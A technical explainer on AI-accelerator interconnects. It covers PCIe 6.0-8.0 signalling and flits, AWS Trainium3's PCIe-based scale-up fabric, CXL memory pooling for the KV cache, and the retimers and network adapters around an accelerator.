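Up to PCIe 5.0, a lane sent each bit as one of two voltages. At 32 GT/s, such a signal alternates at up to 16 GHz. *PCIe 7.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2023) gives the loss at that frequency as about 1 decibel per inch on a good circuit board, so a tenth of the signal's power is left after ten inches. Doubling the frequency would have increased the loss and shortened the distance a link could span.

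PCIe 6.0 instead keeps the frequency and sends two bits at a time using four voltage levels, a method called PAM4. The levels are a third as far apart as they would be with two, so noise can more easily turn one into another. PCIe limits the damage by numbering the levels so that neighbours differ in only one bit, but errors are still far more common than with two levels. The design assumes that they start at a rate of up to one per million bits.

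Four-level signals also cause errors in Ethernet, which uses strong error correction that Das Sharma says adds about 100 nanoseconds. In PCIe, that delay would affect every load and store. PCIe 6.0 instead uses a weaker code that corrects small errors within a nanosecond or two. It then runs a strong check for remaining errors and resends the block if the check fails. By Das Sharma's figures, about five blocks in a million need resending and each resend adds around 100 nanoseconds, so resends add an average of less than a thousandth of a nanosecond per block. They take up 0.05% of the bandwidth, even if the sender also repeats everything that followed the damaged block.

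Error correction works on fixed-size blocks, but PCIe packets vary in length, so PCIe 6.0 introduced the 256-byte flit. Each flit has 236 bytes for packets, 6 for acknowledgements and credits, 8 for error detection and 6 for error correction. Sequence numbers and resends now apply to flits instead of packets.

The receiver must collect a whole flit before checking it, which slightly delays the smallest packets. On sixteen lanes, a packet with no data takes 1.1 nanoseconds to arrive, compared with 0.4 on PCIe 5.0, but a packet with 256 bytes of data takes 3.1 nanoseconds, down from 4.4.

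PCIe 7.0 keeps the four signal levels, the flit and the error correction. Unlike PCIe 6.0, it has to raise the frequency, so its fastest signals alternate at 32 GHz. Das Sharma expects the error statistics to become about twice as bad, which he considers well within the design's limits. Distance is the harder problem, and PCI-SIG's 2024 account of the draft in Signal Integrity Journal lists "channel parameters and reach" among the goals.

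### Bandwidth by generation

A 16-lane PCIe 7.0 link has a one-way bandwidth of 128 GT/s × 16 lanes ÷ 8 bits per byte = 256 GB/s before overhead. The same calculation gives the figures for the other generations when their transfer rates are used.

| Version | Specification released | Transfer rate per lane | One-way x16 bandwidth before overhead | After encoding or flit overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
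| 1.0 | 2003 | 2.5 GT/s | 5 GB/s | 4 GB/s |
| 2.0 | 2007 | 5 GT/s | 10 GB/s | 8 GB/s |
| 3.0 | 2010 | 8 GT/s | 16 GB/s | 15.8 GB/s |
| 4.0 | 2017 | 16 GT/s | 32 GB/s | 31.5 GB/s |
| 5.0 | 2019 | 32 GT/s | 64 GB/s | 63 GB/s |
| 6.0 | 2022 | 64 GT/s | 128 GB/s | 118 GB/s |
| 7.0 | 2025 | 128 GT/s | 256 GB/s | 236 GB/s |
| 8.0 | planned for 2028 | 256 GT/s | 512 GB/s | 472 GB/s |

The first two versions sent ten bits for every eight bits of data, and the next three sent 130 for every 128. From 6.0 on, the last column is based on the 236 bytes in each 256-byte flit that carry packets, assuming that the flit stays the same in 8.0.

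Xu and colleagues estimate that tensor parallelism needs 235 to 470 GB/s per accelerator, which is enough to complete each AllReduce in 1 to 2 milliseconds. Over PCIe 6.0, each AllReduce would take 4 milliseconds. One pass through Llama 3.1 405B requires 252 of them, which would take a second in total, about half as long as the arithmetic.

PCIe 7.0 provides 236 GB/s including packet headers, which is 1 GB/s above the bottom of the range. A 16-byte header on every 256 bytes of data would reduce this to 222 GB/s, below the range. The accelerator may also need the same sixteen lanes to communicate with its processor, storage and network adapter. Reaching the top of the range would require PCIe 8.0, which would barely do so even before subtracting headers.

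### Where PCIe falls short as an accelerator fabric

More lanes would solve the bandwidth problem, but a device customarily uses at most sixteen. Matching the 900 GB/s of a Blackwell GPU's NVLink would take 113 lanes of PCIe 6.0. Each lane needs its own wires and its own circuits at the edge of the chip, and takes up part of a switch.

The tree also creates bottlenecks. Suppose a PCIe 6.0 system has two switches, each with four accelerators below it and a sixteen-lane link up to the processor. If all four accelerators on one side send data to the other side at once, each gets a quarter of the upward link, or 32 GB/s. Adding a link between the switches would not help under the ordinary rules, because the address ranges define a single path to each device. In an NVL72 rack, by contrast, a GPU can spread its traffic over 18 switches. A PCIe tree also belongs to one root complex, so a large system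 with many processors needs extra hardware to pass data between trees.

PCIe's ordering rules also cause problems. They make the flag at the end of a peer-to-peer transfer reliable, but they let writes to a slow device delay writes to others. Das Sharma writes that this can cause stalls across almost the whole system. A sender cannot safely split ordered writes over several paths, because a later write might overtake an earlier one. Posted writes get no reply, so the sender does not directly know when one has finished.

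PCI-SIG's remedy is unordered I/O, which makes the sender, rather than the network, responsible for ordering. Every write gets a completion, and the sender holds back the flag until the completions for all the data have arrived. Writes can then take different paths and finish in any order. Unordered I/O runs in a separate virtual channel, with its own share of the buffers, so older devices can keep the traditional rules, but every device and switch along the path has to support it. ServeTheHome's *PCI-SIG PCIe 8.0 Specification Draft 0.5 Released* reports that PCI-SIG presents unordered I/O and work it calls MultiLink as part of its answer to the needs of AI systems.

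PCIe is also slow to go from specification to product. According to ServeTheHome, PCI-SIG usually starts preliminary testing two years after a final specification and has a list of approved products after three. PCIe 6.0 took longer. PCI-SIG released the specification in January 2022 and held the first official compliance workshop four and a half years later, in late July 2026. A firm that controls both ends of a link can ship earlier, as AWS did with Trainium3.

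### Trainium3: a scale-up network built on PCIe

*Analyzing Reverse Address Translation Overheads in Multi-GPU Scale-Up Pods* (2026) describes the usual trade-off between NVLink, which is fast but tied to one platform, and PCIe, which is open but has somewhat higher latency and lower efficiency. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accepted these drawbacks and chose PCIe for its Trainium accelerators. In *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) describe the network in detail and attribute the choice to AWS's wish to get to market quickly and cheaply, with several suppliers for each part.

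Trainium2 used PCIe 5.0 links to connect up to 64 chips without scale-up switches. The chips formed a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip connects to its neighbours and the edges wrap round. Patel and colleagues consider this layout adequate for dense models, but in the All-to-All exchanges of mixture-of-experts models, data for distant chips has to share the links in between with other traffic. Trainium3, which AWS launched in December 2025, therefore added switches.

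It also gets round the sixteen-lane limit by giving each chip 160 lanes of PCIe 6.0 for scale-up alone. Of these, 144 are active, for a total of 1,152 GB/s in each direction. They divide into three groups:

- 64 lanes (512 GB/s) go to switches over the rack's backplane, with another 16 in reserve.
- 64 lanes (512 GB/s) go to other Trainium3 chips on the same board.
- 16 lanes (128 GB/s) go to a chip in a second rack.

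AWS keeps the 16 spare lanes for repairs. According to Patel and colleagues, using them for extra bandwidth would help little, because decoding depends more on latency, and a large training job would still wait for whichever rack had broken lanes.

AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* lists 2,048 GiB/s per chip but does not specify whether this covers one direction or both. The figure is consistent with 128 lanes counting both directions (128 × 64 ÷ 8 × 2 = 2,048, although the result is in GB/s, not GiB/s), which would be all the active lanes except those to the second rack. AWS calls the link NeuronLink-v4 and the switch NeuronSwitch-v1, and its documentation does not mention PCIe. Futuriom's *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3* (2025) reports that the switch is based on technology from Astera Labs, an American maker of connectivity chips.

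Trainium3 comes in scale-up domains of 64 and 144 chips, each spread over two racks. Every chip can reach every other in its domain, which AWS describes as all-to-all connectivity, but in the first version of the hardware many routes take several hops because the switches have too few ports. Astera Labs' first Scorpio X switch has 160 lanes, which AWS divides into 20 ports of eight lanes. Each rack of the smaller system has 32 chips, so AWS uses two planes per rack and connects each chip to only one of them. Data going to a chip on the other plane in the other rack takes three hops and may pass through other Trainium3 chips.

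The larger system needs four planes per rack, and small switches on each board to move data between planes. Patel and colleagues count 184 switch chips per rack, including 144 of these small switches. A Blackwell NVL72 rack connects the same number of accelerators with 18 switch chips, and every pair of GPUs is one hop apart. AWS says the extra hops have little effect on latency. Patel and colleagues agree, because Trainium3 can forward data and run collectives in its on-chip memory without going through HBM. They still advise engineers to minimize hops when arranging the model, for example by placing expert groups inside one rack and using the links between racks for tensor parallelism.

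A switch with 320 lanes and 40 ports connects every pair of chips in a 32-chip rack within one hop. The 72-chip rack would still need two planes. As a third step, AWS plans a UALink switch with at least 72 ports, enough for each plane to connect all the chips in a rack.

### PCIe fabric switches

Astera Labs announced in May 2026 that its 320-lane Scorpio X switch was shipping. At PCIe 6.0 speed, 320 lanes carry 2.56 TB/s in each direction, about 70% of the 3.6 TB/s of a Blackwell NVLink switch chip. The company says that accelerators can use the switch with ordinary loads and stores, and that its in-network computing circuits speed up collectives by up to two times. Typical gains are likely to be smaller, since that figure is the manufacturer's best case. In an August 2026 financial statement on its *Scorpio Smart Fabric Switch* page, Astera Labs said it expected rising production of the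 switch to drive revenue in the third quarter.

Patel and colleagues report that AWS planned to use Broadcom's 144-lane PEX90144 PCIe switch as a backup for the first Scorpio X. The switch supports up to 72 ports, but only with two lanes each, and narrower ports take longer to transmit each packet. AWS would probably use 18 or 36 wider ports instead, and so gain little from the switch's higher maximum port count.

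AWS is moving away from PCIe. NVIDIA says AWS will use NVLink Fusion, a programme that opens NVLink to other firms' chips, for Trainium4. Patel and colleagues expect a second version of Trainium4 with UALink. Other protocols will still use PCIe's signalling. CXL runs over PCIe wiring, and UALink has a 128 Gb/s version derived from PCIe.

### PCIe 6.0 and 7.0 hardware in late 2026

PCIe 6.0 is now in volume use, although formal approval of products has only just begun. Astera Labs passed the first compliance workshop with both a switch and a retimer, a chip that receives a weakened signal and sends out a fresh copy, Yue reports in *Industry-Leading, High-Volume Scorpio Smart Fabric Switches and Aries Smart Retimers Achieve Compliance*. The products had to work with more than 20 devices from other PCI-SIG members and pass separate electrical and protocol tests. The chip-design company Cadence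 also passed, with an eight-lane interface at the full 64 GT/s, according to I-Connect007. Positron AI has licensed Cadence's PCIe 6.0 circuits for an inference accelerator.

Other parts of the computer have been slower to adopt PCIe 6.0. In the larger Trainium3 system, AWS's Graviton4 processor supports only PCIe 5.0, so each board needs two converter chips between the processor and the accelerators. PCIe 6.0 drives were only reaching the market in August 2026, after what Tom's Hardware's *The current state of PCIe 6.0 SSDs and controllers* calls "years of delays".

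PCI-SIG announced PCIe 7.0 in June 2022 and released the specification to members three years later. A supporting statement in the press release, which SemiWiki reproduces, said data centres were ready to start deploying networks built on it. This was optimistic, since *PCIe 7.0 Roundup* (Hertz, 2026) reports that in May 2026 suppliers were still introducing the test equipment and clock chips engineers need to develop PCIe 7.0 products. In October, Astera Labs announced what *Медь и оптика* (ServerNews, 2026) describes as the industry's first PCIe 7.0 retimers. Silicon Motion expects the first samples of its PCIe 7.0 drive controller in the second half of 2027, according to *128 ГБ/с для накопителей* (Darth Sahara, 2026).

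On PCI-SIG's usual timetable, the first list of approved PCIe 7.0 products would appear in 2028. If 7.0 takes as long as 6.0 did, the list will appear at the end of 2029.

### Optical links and the PCIe 8.0 draft

According to Das Sharma, copper PCIe cables reach only a metre or two at these speeds, while optical ones could reach tens of metres and connect devices across several racks. PCI-SIG puts a retimer of the same type at each end of the optical connection. The standard defines how the retimers behave towards the PCIe devices and lets the manufacturer choose the optical technology between them. PCI-SIG therefore doesn't have to choose among competing optical designs, but the two ends have to come as a matched pair.

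PCI-SIG added these retimers to PCIe 6.0 and 7.0 through an amendment in June 2025 and, according to ServeTheHome, plans further optical updates for PCIe 8.0. Its CopprLink specifications for copper cables cover PCIe 5.0 and 6.0, and it plans to extend them to 7.0 and 8.0.

PCIe 8.0 reached draft 0.5 in 2026, after draft 0.3 in September 2025. In its announcement in Signal Integrity Journal, PCI-SIG calls this the official first draft and says the final specification remains on track for release by 2028. The target is 256 GT/s per lane, again with four-level signalling and flits. PCI-SIG also lists "evaluating new connector technology" as an objective, so it had not yet settled the connector design. If a list of approved products follows after the usual three years, it would appear in 2031. PCIe 8.0's 512 GB/s would still be little more than half of the 900 GB/s that NVLink already gives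 each Blackwell GPU.

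## CXL: sharing memory between processors and devices

Compute Express Link (CXL) runs over PCIe's wires and slots and lets processors and devices cache each other's memory. Over plain PCIe, an accelerator can read the processor's memory, but it cannot keep a cached copy that the hardware deletes when the original changes. The processor also cannot cache the accelerator's memory. Programs therefore tend to copy whole data structures to the accelerator and back, even when the accelerator needs only a few entries.

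*An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect* (Das Sharma, Blankenship and Berger, 2023) names this as one of the problems that motivated CXL, which Intel designed and handed to an industry consortium in 2019. A CXL device starts up at 2.5 GT/s, like any PCIe device, and switches to CXL if the other end supports it.

### Protocols and device types

A CXL link can carry three protocols:

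- CXL.io is PCIe with small additions. Every CXL device uses it for start-up, configuration and DMA.
- CXL.cache lets a device cache the processor's memory.
- CXL.mem lets the processor use memory on a device as though it were its own, and cache it.

Devices need only the protocols that suit their job, and the first version of the standard sorted them into three types.

| Device type | Protocols | Typical device |
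|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | CXL.io, CXL.cache | Network adapter that works on data in the processor's memory |
| Type 2 | CXL.io, CXL.cache, CXL.mem | Accelerator with its own memory |
| Type 3 | CXL.io, CXL.mem | Memory expander |

CXL.cache and CXL.mem move data in cache lines, the 64-byte blocks that process
caches use. Their circuits can be simpler and faster than PCIe's because every transfer is the same size and few ordering rules apply. A device takes about 275 nanoseconds to read an Intel Xeon's memory over CXL.io, measured at the chip's pins. The specification's target for a CXL.mem read from a device is 80 nanoseconds.

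In CXL, the processor does most of the work of keeping caches coherent. A device only has to follow a small set of commands, while the processor tracks the other caches and resolves conflicts between them. In older coherent links, such as those between the processors of a large server, every chip had to run the same complicated protocol.

### A cached read of device memory

Suppose a processor core needs a cache line, X, from the memory of a Type 2 accelerator.

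1. The core finds no copy of X in the processor's caches. The home agent, the circuit that records which caches hold which lines, recognises the address as the accelerator's.
2. The home agent sends a CXL.mem read, marked to show that the processor will keep a read-only copy.
3. The accelerator checks its own cache for a newer version of X. If there is none, it reads X from its memory.
4. The accelerator records that the processor may hold a copy, and returns the data.
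5. The core stores X in its cache. Later reads of X do not use the link at all.

Coherence slows the accelerator down when it has to change X. Its record shows that the processor may hold a copy, so it first sends a request for ownership over CXL.cache. The accelerator can write only after the processor deletes its copies and confirms over CXL.mem. This exchange, which CXL calls a bias flip, carries no data but delays the write by a round trip. If the core then reads X again, all 64 bytes cross the link again. Coherence therefore helps most when one chip reads the same data repeatedly, and helps little when two chips take turns writing it.

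*Cohet* (2025), a research project on coherent computing, measured the saving in the opposite direction, with an FPGA (a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure) reading the processor's memory. A read took 115 nanoseconds when the line was already in the FPGA's cache, 576 when it came from the processor's cache and 688 when it came from memory. Even the read from memory took 68% less time than a 64-byte DMA transfer, because DMA needs setting up first. That advantage applies to small reads, since the set-up time matters much less in a transfer of several megabytes.

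Headers and error checks take up some of the bandwidth. Das Sharma and colleagues calculate that a device reading the processor's memory over sixteen lanes gets 56.6 of the raw 64 GB/s at 32 GT/s, and 112 of 128 GB/s at 64 GT/s.

### From direct attachment to fabrics

| Version | Released | Transfer rate per lane | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.1 | 2019 | 32 GT/s | Devices attached directly to one computer |
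| 2.0 | 2020 | 32 GT/s | One layer of switches, memory pooling |
| 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 | 2022–2024 | 64 GT/s | Several layers of switches, memory sharing |
| 4.0 | 2025 | 128 GT/s | Bundled ports, native two-lane links |

With CXL 1.x, a memory device can be used by only one computer, so operators have to give each server enough memory for its most demanding job. Much of that memory goes unused the rest of the time.

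CXL 2.0 reduces this waste through pooling. A switch connects several servers to a set of memory devices. Control software called a fabric manager can divide one device into as many as 16 parts, assign each part to a different server, and later move a part to another server without a restart. Each part belongs to only one server at a time. The CXL Consortium's *Introducing the CXL 4.0 Specification* (2025) cites an early study, Pond, in which pooling saved 9% of memory.

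CXL 3.0 added sharing, which lets several servers cache the same line while the hardware keeps their copies consistent. The memory device keeps a directory of the servers that hold each line. If servers 1 and 3 hold copies of line X and server 4 needs to write it, the device sends servers 1 and 3 a "back-invalidate" message, waits for both to confirm they have deleted their copies, and then gives server 4 the line. An accelerator can use the same message to recall lines from its host processor. The accelerator then has to track only the lines the processor has cached, not the state of its entire memory, so it can open much more of that memory to coherent access.

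CXL 3.0 also removed the restriction to a tree topology. Each device or server in the fabric can have a 12-bit ID, which allows up to 4,096 of them, and switches forward traffic by ID instead of looking up memory addresses. CXL 3.0 uses PCIe's unordered I/O, so traffic can take several paths, and a device can reach memory on the same switch without going through a processor. The formats for large fabrics are optional, so a product labeled "CXL 3.x" may not support them.

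### Bundled ports in CXL 4.0

The CXL Consortium (2025) released CXL 4.0 on 18 November 2025. It uses PCIe 7.0 signalling and allows several ports to be bundled for accelerators that need more bandwidth than one link can carry.

A sixteen-lane port carries 256 GB/s in each direction, as in PCIe 7.0. *Introducing Compute Express Link (CXL) 4.0*, by Benavides and Wagh, gives the example of an accelerator that uses three such ports for 768 GB/s each way. If 14/16 of the link's bandwidth carries data during reads, as in CXL 3.x, about 672 GB/s of this is data. The three ports together would still be slower than NVLink-C2C, at 900 GB/s, and would take up 48 of the 96 lanes that NVIDIA lists for its Vera processor in a Vera Rubin system.

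Each port in a bundle sends its own flits, and the accelerator spreads its requests over all of them. At least one port must support the full standard, but the others can be "streamlined" ports, which leave out older formats to save chip area and power. According to the CXL Consortium's *"Introducing the CXL 4.0 Specification" Webinar Q&A Recap*, the software that lists a computer's devices detects several, but the driver manages them as one, and applications use them as a single accelerator. Existing software can use the ports individually but must be changed to use them as a bundle.

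CXL 4.0 also makes two-lane links a normal option. Earlier versions allowed them only as a fallback when some lanes of a wider link failed. At 128 GT/s, two lanes carry 32 GB/s, as much as eight lanes did in CXL 2.0, so a processor can connect four times as many memory devices at that bandwidth with the same number of lanes.

### Extra memory for processors

CXL's most established use is to give a processor more memory than its own memory channels can hold. The usual way to add memory is another DDR channel, which takes about 200 signal pins for 50 GB/s, according to Das Sharma and colleagues. A sixteen-lane CXL link at 32 GT/s uses 64 pins and carries 64 GB/s in each direction.

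Marvell sells a memory controller for this purpose, Structera X, that adds up to 4 TB of DDR5 memory or 6 TB of the older DDR4, with 200 GB/s of bandwidth. The DDR4 version lets operators reuse memory from retired servers. Marvell says Structera X is shipping to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, but names no customers and gives no volumes (Burke, 2026, *Marvell Scales AI Memory to 48TB Behind a Single CXL Switch*).

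The extra memory is slower than the processor's own. Das Sharma and colleagues estimate that a read takes 170 nanoseconds from a directly attached device and less than 100 from the processor's own memory. *Modeling the Potential of Message-Free Communication via CXL.mem* (2025) cites studies of memory inside a single server that found an added delay of 100 to 200 nanoseconds and a bandwidth loss of about 20%. Software can limit the effect by keeping the most heavily used data in local memory.

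### The latency of a switched pool

A switch adds more delay, though published figures vary. Das Sharma and colleagues estimated 250 nanoseconds for a read through one switch. Guo, Shriver and Liu measured 220.5 nanoseconds and 47.2 GB/s in *Building A CSFQ-Inspired Transport for Switched CXL Memory Pooling* (2026), using servers with Intel processors and a CXL 2.0 switch from XConn, since bought by Marvell. *Beluga* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimum of about 750 nanoseconds for a switch in the same product family. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) gives 800 to 900 nanoseconds for the Beluga system and 350 for its own optical design, the latter based partly on simulation.

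The systems had different adapters and layouts, which may explain some of the gap. A pool can be from roughly two to more than seven times as slow as local memory, so buyers have to test the exact configuration they plan to use.

Contention can matter more than the latency of an idle pool. Guo and colleagues, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Intel, ran a program that made one small read at a time while they gradually added other reads through the same adapter. The program began to slow when total traffic reached only 30% of the adapter's capacity. Near saturation, its latency rose from 230 to 1,624 nanoseconds and its bandwidth fell by 82.6%. The adapter distributed traffic unevenly over its internal queues.

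They found a related problem in the switch. When one stream made 4 KB requests and another made 64-byte requests, the large requests took nearly 97.8% of the bandwidth. Credit-based flow control prevents data loss but does not divide a link fairly. To address this, the researchers wrote software that estimates the available bandwidth and limits how fast each program can send requests. It made the applications they tested 2 to 3.5 times as fast.

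### Pooled memory for the key-value cache

AI companies are interested in CXL pools mainly for storing the key-value (KV) cache. A language model computes a set of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it reads or writes, and reuses them for each later token. Storing them avoids recomputing them but takes a lot of memory. Yang and colleagues put the cache for 50 million tokens of Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, at about 20 TB. If several servers can reach the same cache, any of them can continue a conversation or reuse a document that another has already processed.

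Existing systems usually spread this cache over the memory of many servers and fetch it by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network adapter reads another server's memory without involving that server's processor. Setting up each transfer is slow. In Yang and colleagues' test, a 16 KB transfer to a GPU took 10.55 microseconds, but moving the data took only 2.68 of those. The cache is also scattered in many pieces, so one block may need 128 separate transfers. With CXL, the GPU can read the pieces with ordinary load instructions.

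Alibaba Cloud's Beluga connects GPU servers to an 8 TB memory pool through XConn switches. Its engineers tested it on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs each, running Qwen-32B on questions about long documents. They compared it with MoonCake, an RDMA-based system, and gave each system a 2 TB cache. The first run filled the cache, and the second repeated the requests with everything already stored.

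| Measurement | MoonCake (RDMA) | Beluga (CXL) |
|---|---|---|
| First run: average time to first token | 19.66 s | 17.22 s |
| First run: requests per second | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| Second run: average time to first token | 13.00 s | 1.36 s |
| Second run: requests per second | 1.54 | 11.32 |

The widely quoted result, 7.35 times the throughput, comes from the second run, in which the pool held the data for every request. In the first run, the pool held the data for 30% of requests, and throughput rose by only 21.5%. A real service would probably fall between the two.

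The comparison also reflects differences in software. When the engineers timed only the cache transfers, CXL reduced latency by 36% to 39%, far less than the 89.6% reduction in time to first token. They attribute part of MoonCake's delay to extra copying and memory allocation in its software, which its developers were working to reduce.

CXL 2.0 does not keep the caches of different servers consistent, so Beluga's software has to ensure that new data reaches the pool and that readers do not use old copies. A processor took 2.41 microseconds to write 16 KB with instructions that bypass its cache, but 282 microseconds when the engineers turned off caching for that memory and used ordinary writes.

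A cache pool suits newer models particularly well. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, uses sparse attention, so each new token draws on only 2,048 selected cache entries per layer. *SAC* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) kept the cache in a CXL pool and fetched only the selected entries. Compared with an RDMA system that first copied the entire cache to the server, this raised throughput 2.1 times and cut the time to first token by a factor of 9.7. It was only 9% slower than keeping the cache in the server's own memory. However, the test used a single eight-GPU server, so it did not measure the effect of several servers competing for the pool.

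Early evidence on that question is less favourable. *Shared CXL memory pools come with steep software tax* (Downing, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington measured four servers sharing one pool and found software overhead high enough to threaten scaling to more servers.

Marvell (2026) advertises up to 4.8 times the inference throughput and an 82.7% shorter time to first token with a 16 TB pool shared by eight GPUs and a two-processor server. These are the company's own data, and it does not state which model it used or what proportion of requests were already in the cache. The Beluga results show how much that proportion matters. The 4.8 figure is close to a 4.79-fold gain over MoonCake that Yang and colleagues mention in their introduction, but Marvell does not link the two. Both results are plausible as best cases for cached requests, but not as typical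 gains.

### CXL 3.x products in late 2026

The clearest example of a CXL 3.x product on sale in early December 2026 is NVIDIA's Vera processor, which supports CXL 3.1. NVIDIA's *Delivering Vera* describes it as shipping at scale. Most of the other parts needed for a complete system are at an earlier stage:

- **Processors:** AMD's Venice also supports CXL 3.1, according to ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice*. TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for the 256-core model and 2027 for the full range.
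- **FPGAs:** AMD (2024) announced CXL 3.1 support in its Versal Premium Series Gen 2, with production shipments planned from the second half of 2026.
- **Switches:** Marvell planned to send customers samples of its first CXL 3.x switch, the Structera S 30260, in the third quarter of 2026. The switch has 260 lanes and connects 16 or 32 processors or accelerators to as much as 48 TB of memory.
- **Memory controllers:** Montage, a Chinese chip company, has begun pilot production of a CXL 3.2 controller, as Li (2026), in *Montage brings CXL 3.2 memory expansion to AI data centres*, reports. Marvell expects the first samples of its own CXL 3.2 controllers in early 2027, according to *Marvell Structera X* (2026).
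- **Memory modules:** Samsung postponed mass production of its CXL 3.1 modules because Intel's and AMD's new server processors were late, Li (2026), in *Samsung's CXL 3.1 memory delay lays bare Intel, AMD server platform lag*, writes.

Systems in use therefore still rely largely on CXL 1.1 and 2.0. In December 2025, the CXL Consortium described memory expansion as widely deployed, pooling as promising in trials, and CXL 3.x chips as still in development.

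### Why accelerators use other links to reach one another

CXL 3.0 allows fabrics of thousands of devices, and its supporters once expected it to connect accelerators as well as memory. In *CXL Is Dead In The AI Era*, Patel and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) argue that it cannot compete as a link between accelerators, mainly because space along the edges of a chip is limited. Signals generally leave a chip at its edges, and on an H100 the HBM takes up two sides, so every other link has to fit in the remaining space. NVIDIA gave PCIe only sixteen lanes, which provide 64 GB/s, and used much more of the edge for NVLink, which provides 450 GB/s.

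Even allowing for that difference in space, they estimate that Ethernet-style circuits such as NVLink's carry about three times as much data per millimetre of edge as PCIe's. They attribute this to PCIe's need for low latency, which rules out strong error correction and so requires a cleaner signal. However, they overstate the difference in error tolerance by giving PCIe 6.0's limit as one error in 10^12 bits. PCIe 6.0 allows one in a million before correction, so Ethernet's limit of one in 10,000 is 100 times looser, not 100 million times.

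The threefold estimate is roughly the ratio of lane speeds at the time, when Ethernet-style lanes ran at 100 Gb/s and PCIe 5.0 lanes at 32. The ratio stayed about the same when Ethernet-style lanes reached 200 Gb/s and PCIe reached 64. CXL 4.0, at 128 GT/s, would reduce it to about 1.6 if Ethernet-style lanes stayed at 200 Gb/s, but they will probably get faster before CXL 4.0 accelerators arrive.

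The overhead of coherence increases as a fabric grows. If a memory device keeps two bits of state and one bit per server for every 64-byte line, the directory for 16 servers is 3.5% of the size of the data. For 4,096 servers, it would be eight times the size of the data. Designers can let each bit stand for a group of servers, but the device then sends messages to servers that have no copy. Das Sharma and colleagues expect hardware coherence to scale for data that programs mostly read, and suggest that software may do better in some other cases. Coherence overhead is a weaker objection than the lack of bandwidth, because a CXL fabric can also move data without keeping it coherent everywhere.

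Timing has also hurt CXL. The consortium published CXL 3.0 in August 2022, but processors and switches that support it are only now arriving. Patel and Eliahou Ontiveros wrote in 2024 that NVIDIA's GPUs did not support CXL and that, among AMD's accelerators, only the MI300A offered it in practice. Meanwhile, NVIDIA expanded its NVLink domains from eight GPUs to 72.

Those who see CXL as a complement to the accelerator networks accept much of this. Creative Strategies' *Breaking the Memory Wall With CXL* places the most heavily used data in HBM and puts larger working sets and KV cache overflow in the processor's memory and CXL. NVIDIA's Vera similarly combines the technologies, using NVLink-C2C for its GPUs and CXL 3.1 for other devices.

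The Beluga measurements support this division of work. A GPU could read the pool at only 26 GB/s per adapter, because the data passed through the processor's root complex. At that rate, loading the 9.2 GB cache of a 128,000-token DeepSeek-V3.2 request would take about 0.35 seconds, which is acceptable if it happens once per request and avoids a long recalculation. But at the same rate, the AllReduces for one pass of Llama 3.1 405B over a batch of 8,192 tokens would take 4.6 seconds, more than twice as long as the arithmetic.

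The eventual size of the complementary market depends partly on NVIDIA. Burke points out that the company prefers to keep the KV cache in HBM and in the memory of its own processors, and that its racks leave little PCIe space for other firms' memory.

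## XPU attach: the chips around an accelerator

A CXL memory controller is one of several kinds of chip that connect an accelerator to the rest of the machine and help run it. Marvell (2025) called these chips "XPU attach" in a June 2025 presentation to investors. The term names a product category, not a protocol, so different chips may use PCIe, Ethernet or a cloud company's private protocol, and they do not have to work with one another.

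The category is loosely defined. At the event, Marvell listed network interfaces, scale-up fabrics, security and host-management co-processors, and memory expanders and poolers. In a blog post about the event, Marvell also included PCIe retimers and components for co-packaged optics, which put optical links inside the accelerator's package. Converge Digest added power-management chips. Any market-size estimate depends on which of these products it includes.

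### Retimers

Accelerators usually sit on a tray, a board that slides into the rack and often also holds a processor, network adapters and smaller supporting chips. Signals weaken as they travel between these parts, and a retimer partway along the link restores them.

The retimer first boosts the high frequencies, which the board weakens most, and subtracts the echoes of earlier bits. A PCIe lane has no separate timing wire, so the retimer uses the signal itself to determine when each new voltage level begins. It then reads the levels as bits and transmits them as a new signal, which removes any noise too small to have changed a bit. If noise did change a bit, the retimer passes on the error, and the error correction and link-level retry at the ends of the link have to fix it. A cheaper part called a redriver amplifies the signal without reading the bits. It adds less delay and uses less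 power, but it also amplifies the noise.

PCIe 6.0 allows about 32 decibels of loss between two chips, which leaves roughly 1/1,600 of the signal's power. At 1 decibel per inch, 20 inches of circuit board account for 20 decibels, and the chip packages and connectors account for much of the rest. A retimer in the middle gives each half of the path its own 32-decibel allowance. Retimers also let copper cables run longer than the usual metre or two. Converge Digest reports that Marvell's retimers support active electrical cables of up to seven metres.

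A PCIe retimer typically adds about 10 nanoseconds in each direction, so a read that crosses one both ways takes about 20 nanoseconds longer. The delay hardly matters for a bulk transfer, but it is a quarter of the 80-nanosecond target for a CXL.mem read. Retimers for Ethernet-style lanes can add several times as much delay because their signals need more processing.

Retimers also use power. EDACafe's *Marvell Expands Connectivity Portfolio With New PCIe Retimer Product Line* lists a typical power use of 10 watts for Marvell's 16-lane PCIe 6.0 model. That is about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, counting both directions.

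A better receiver in the accelerator can make a retimer unnecessary. In 2025, Marvell demonstrated a 224 Gb/s link over a two-metre cable with 50 decibels of loss, which leaves a hundred-thousandth of the signal's power. But such receivers use area and power on the accelerator.

When a PCIe link starts up, its two ends agree on a speed and tune their signals. A retimer takes part in this exchange, so it has to support the link's protocol. Marvell sells one retimer for both PCIe 6.0 and CXL 3, which share a physical layer.

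### Network adapters

To send a block to another rack, software places a request containing the block's address, length and destination in the network adapter's queue. The adapter reads the block over PCIe, cuts it into packets, adds network headers and sends them. The receiving adapter removes the headers, writes the data into the destination accelerator's memory and reports that the transfer is complete.

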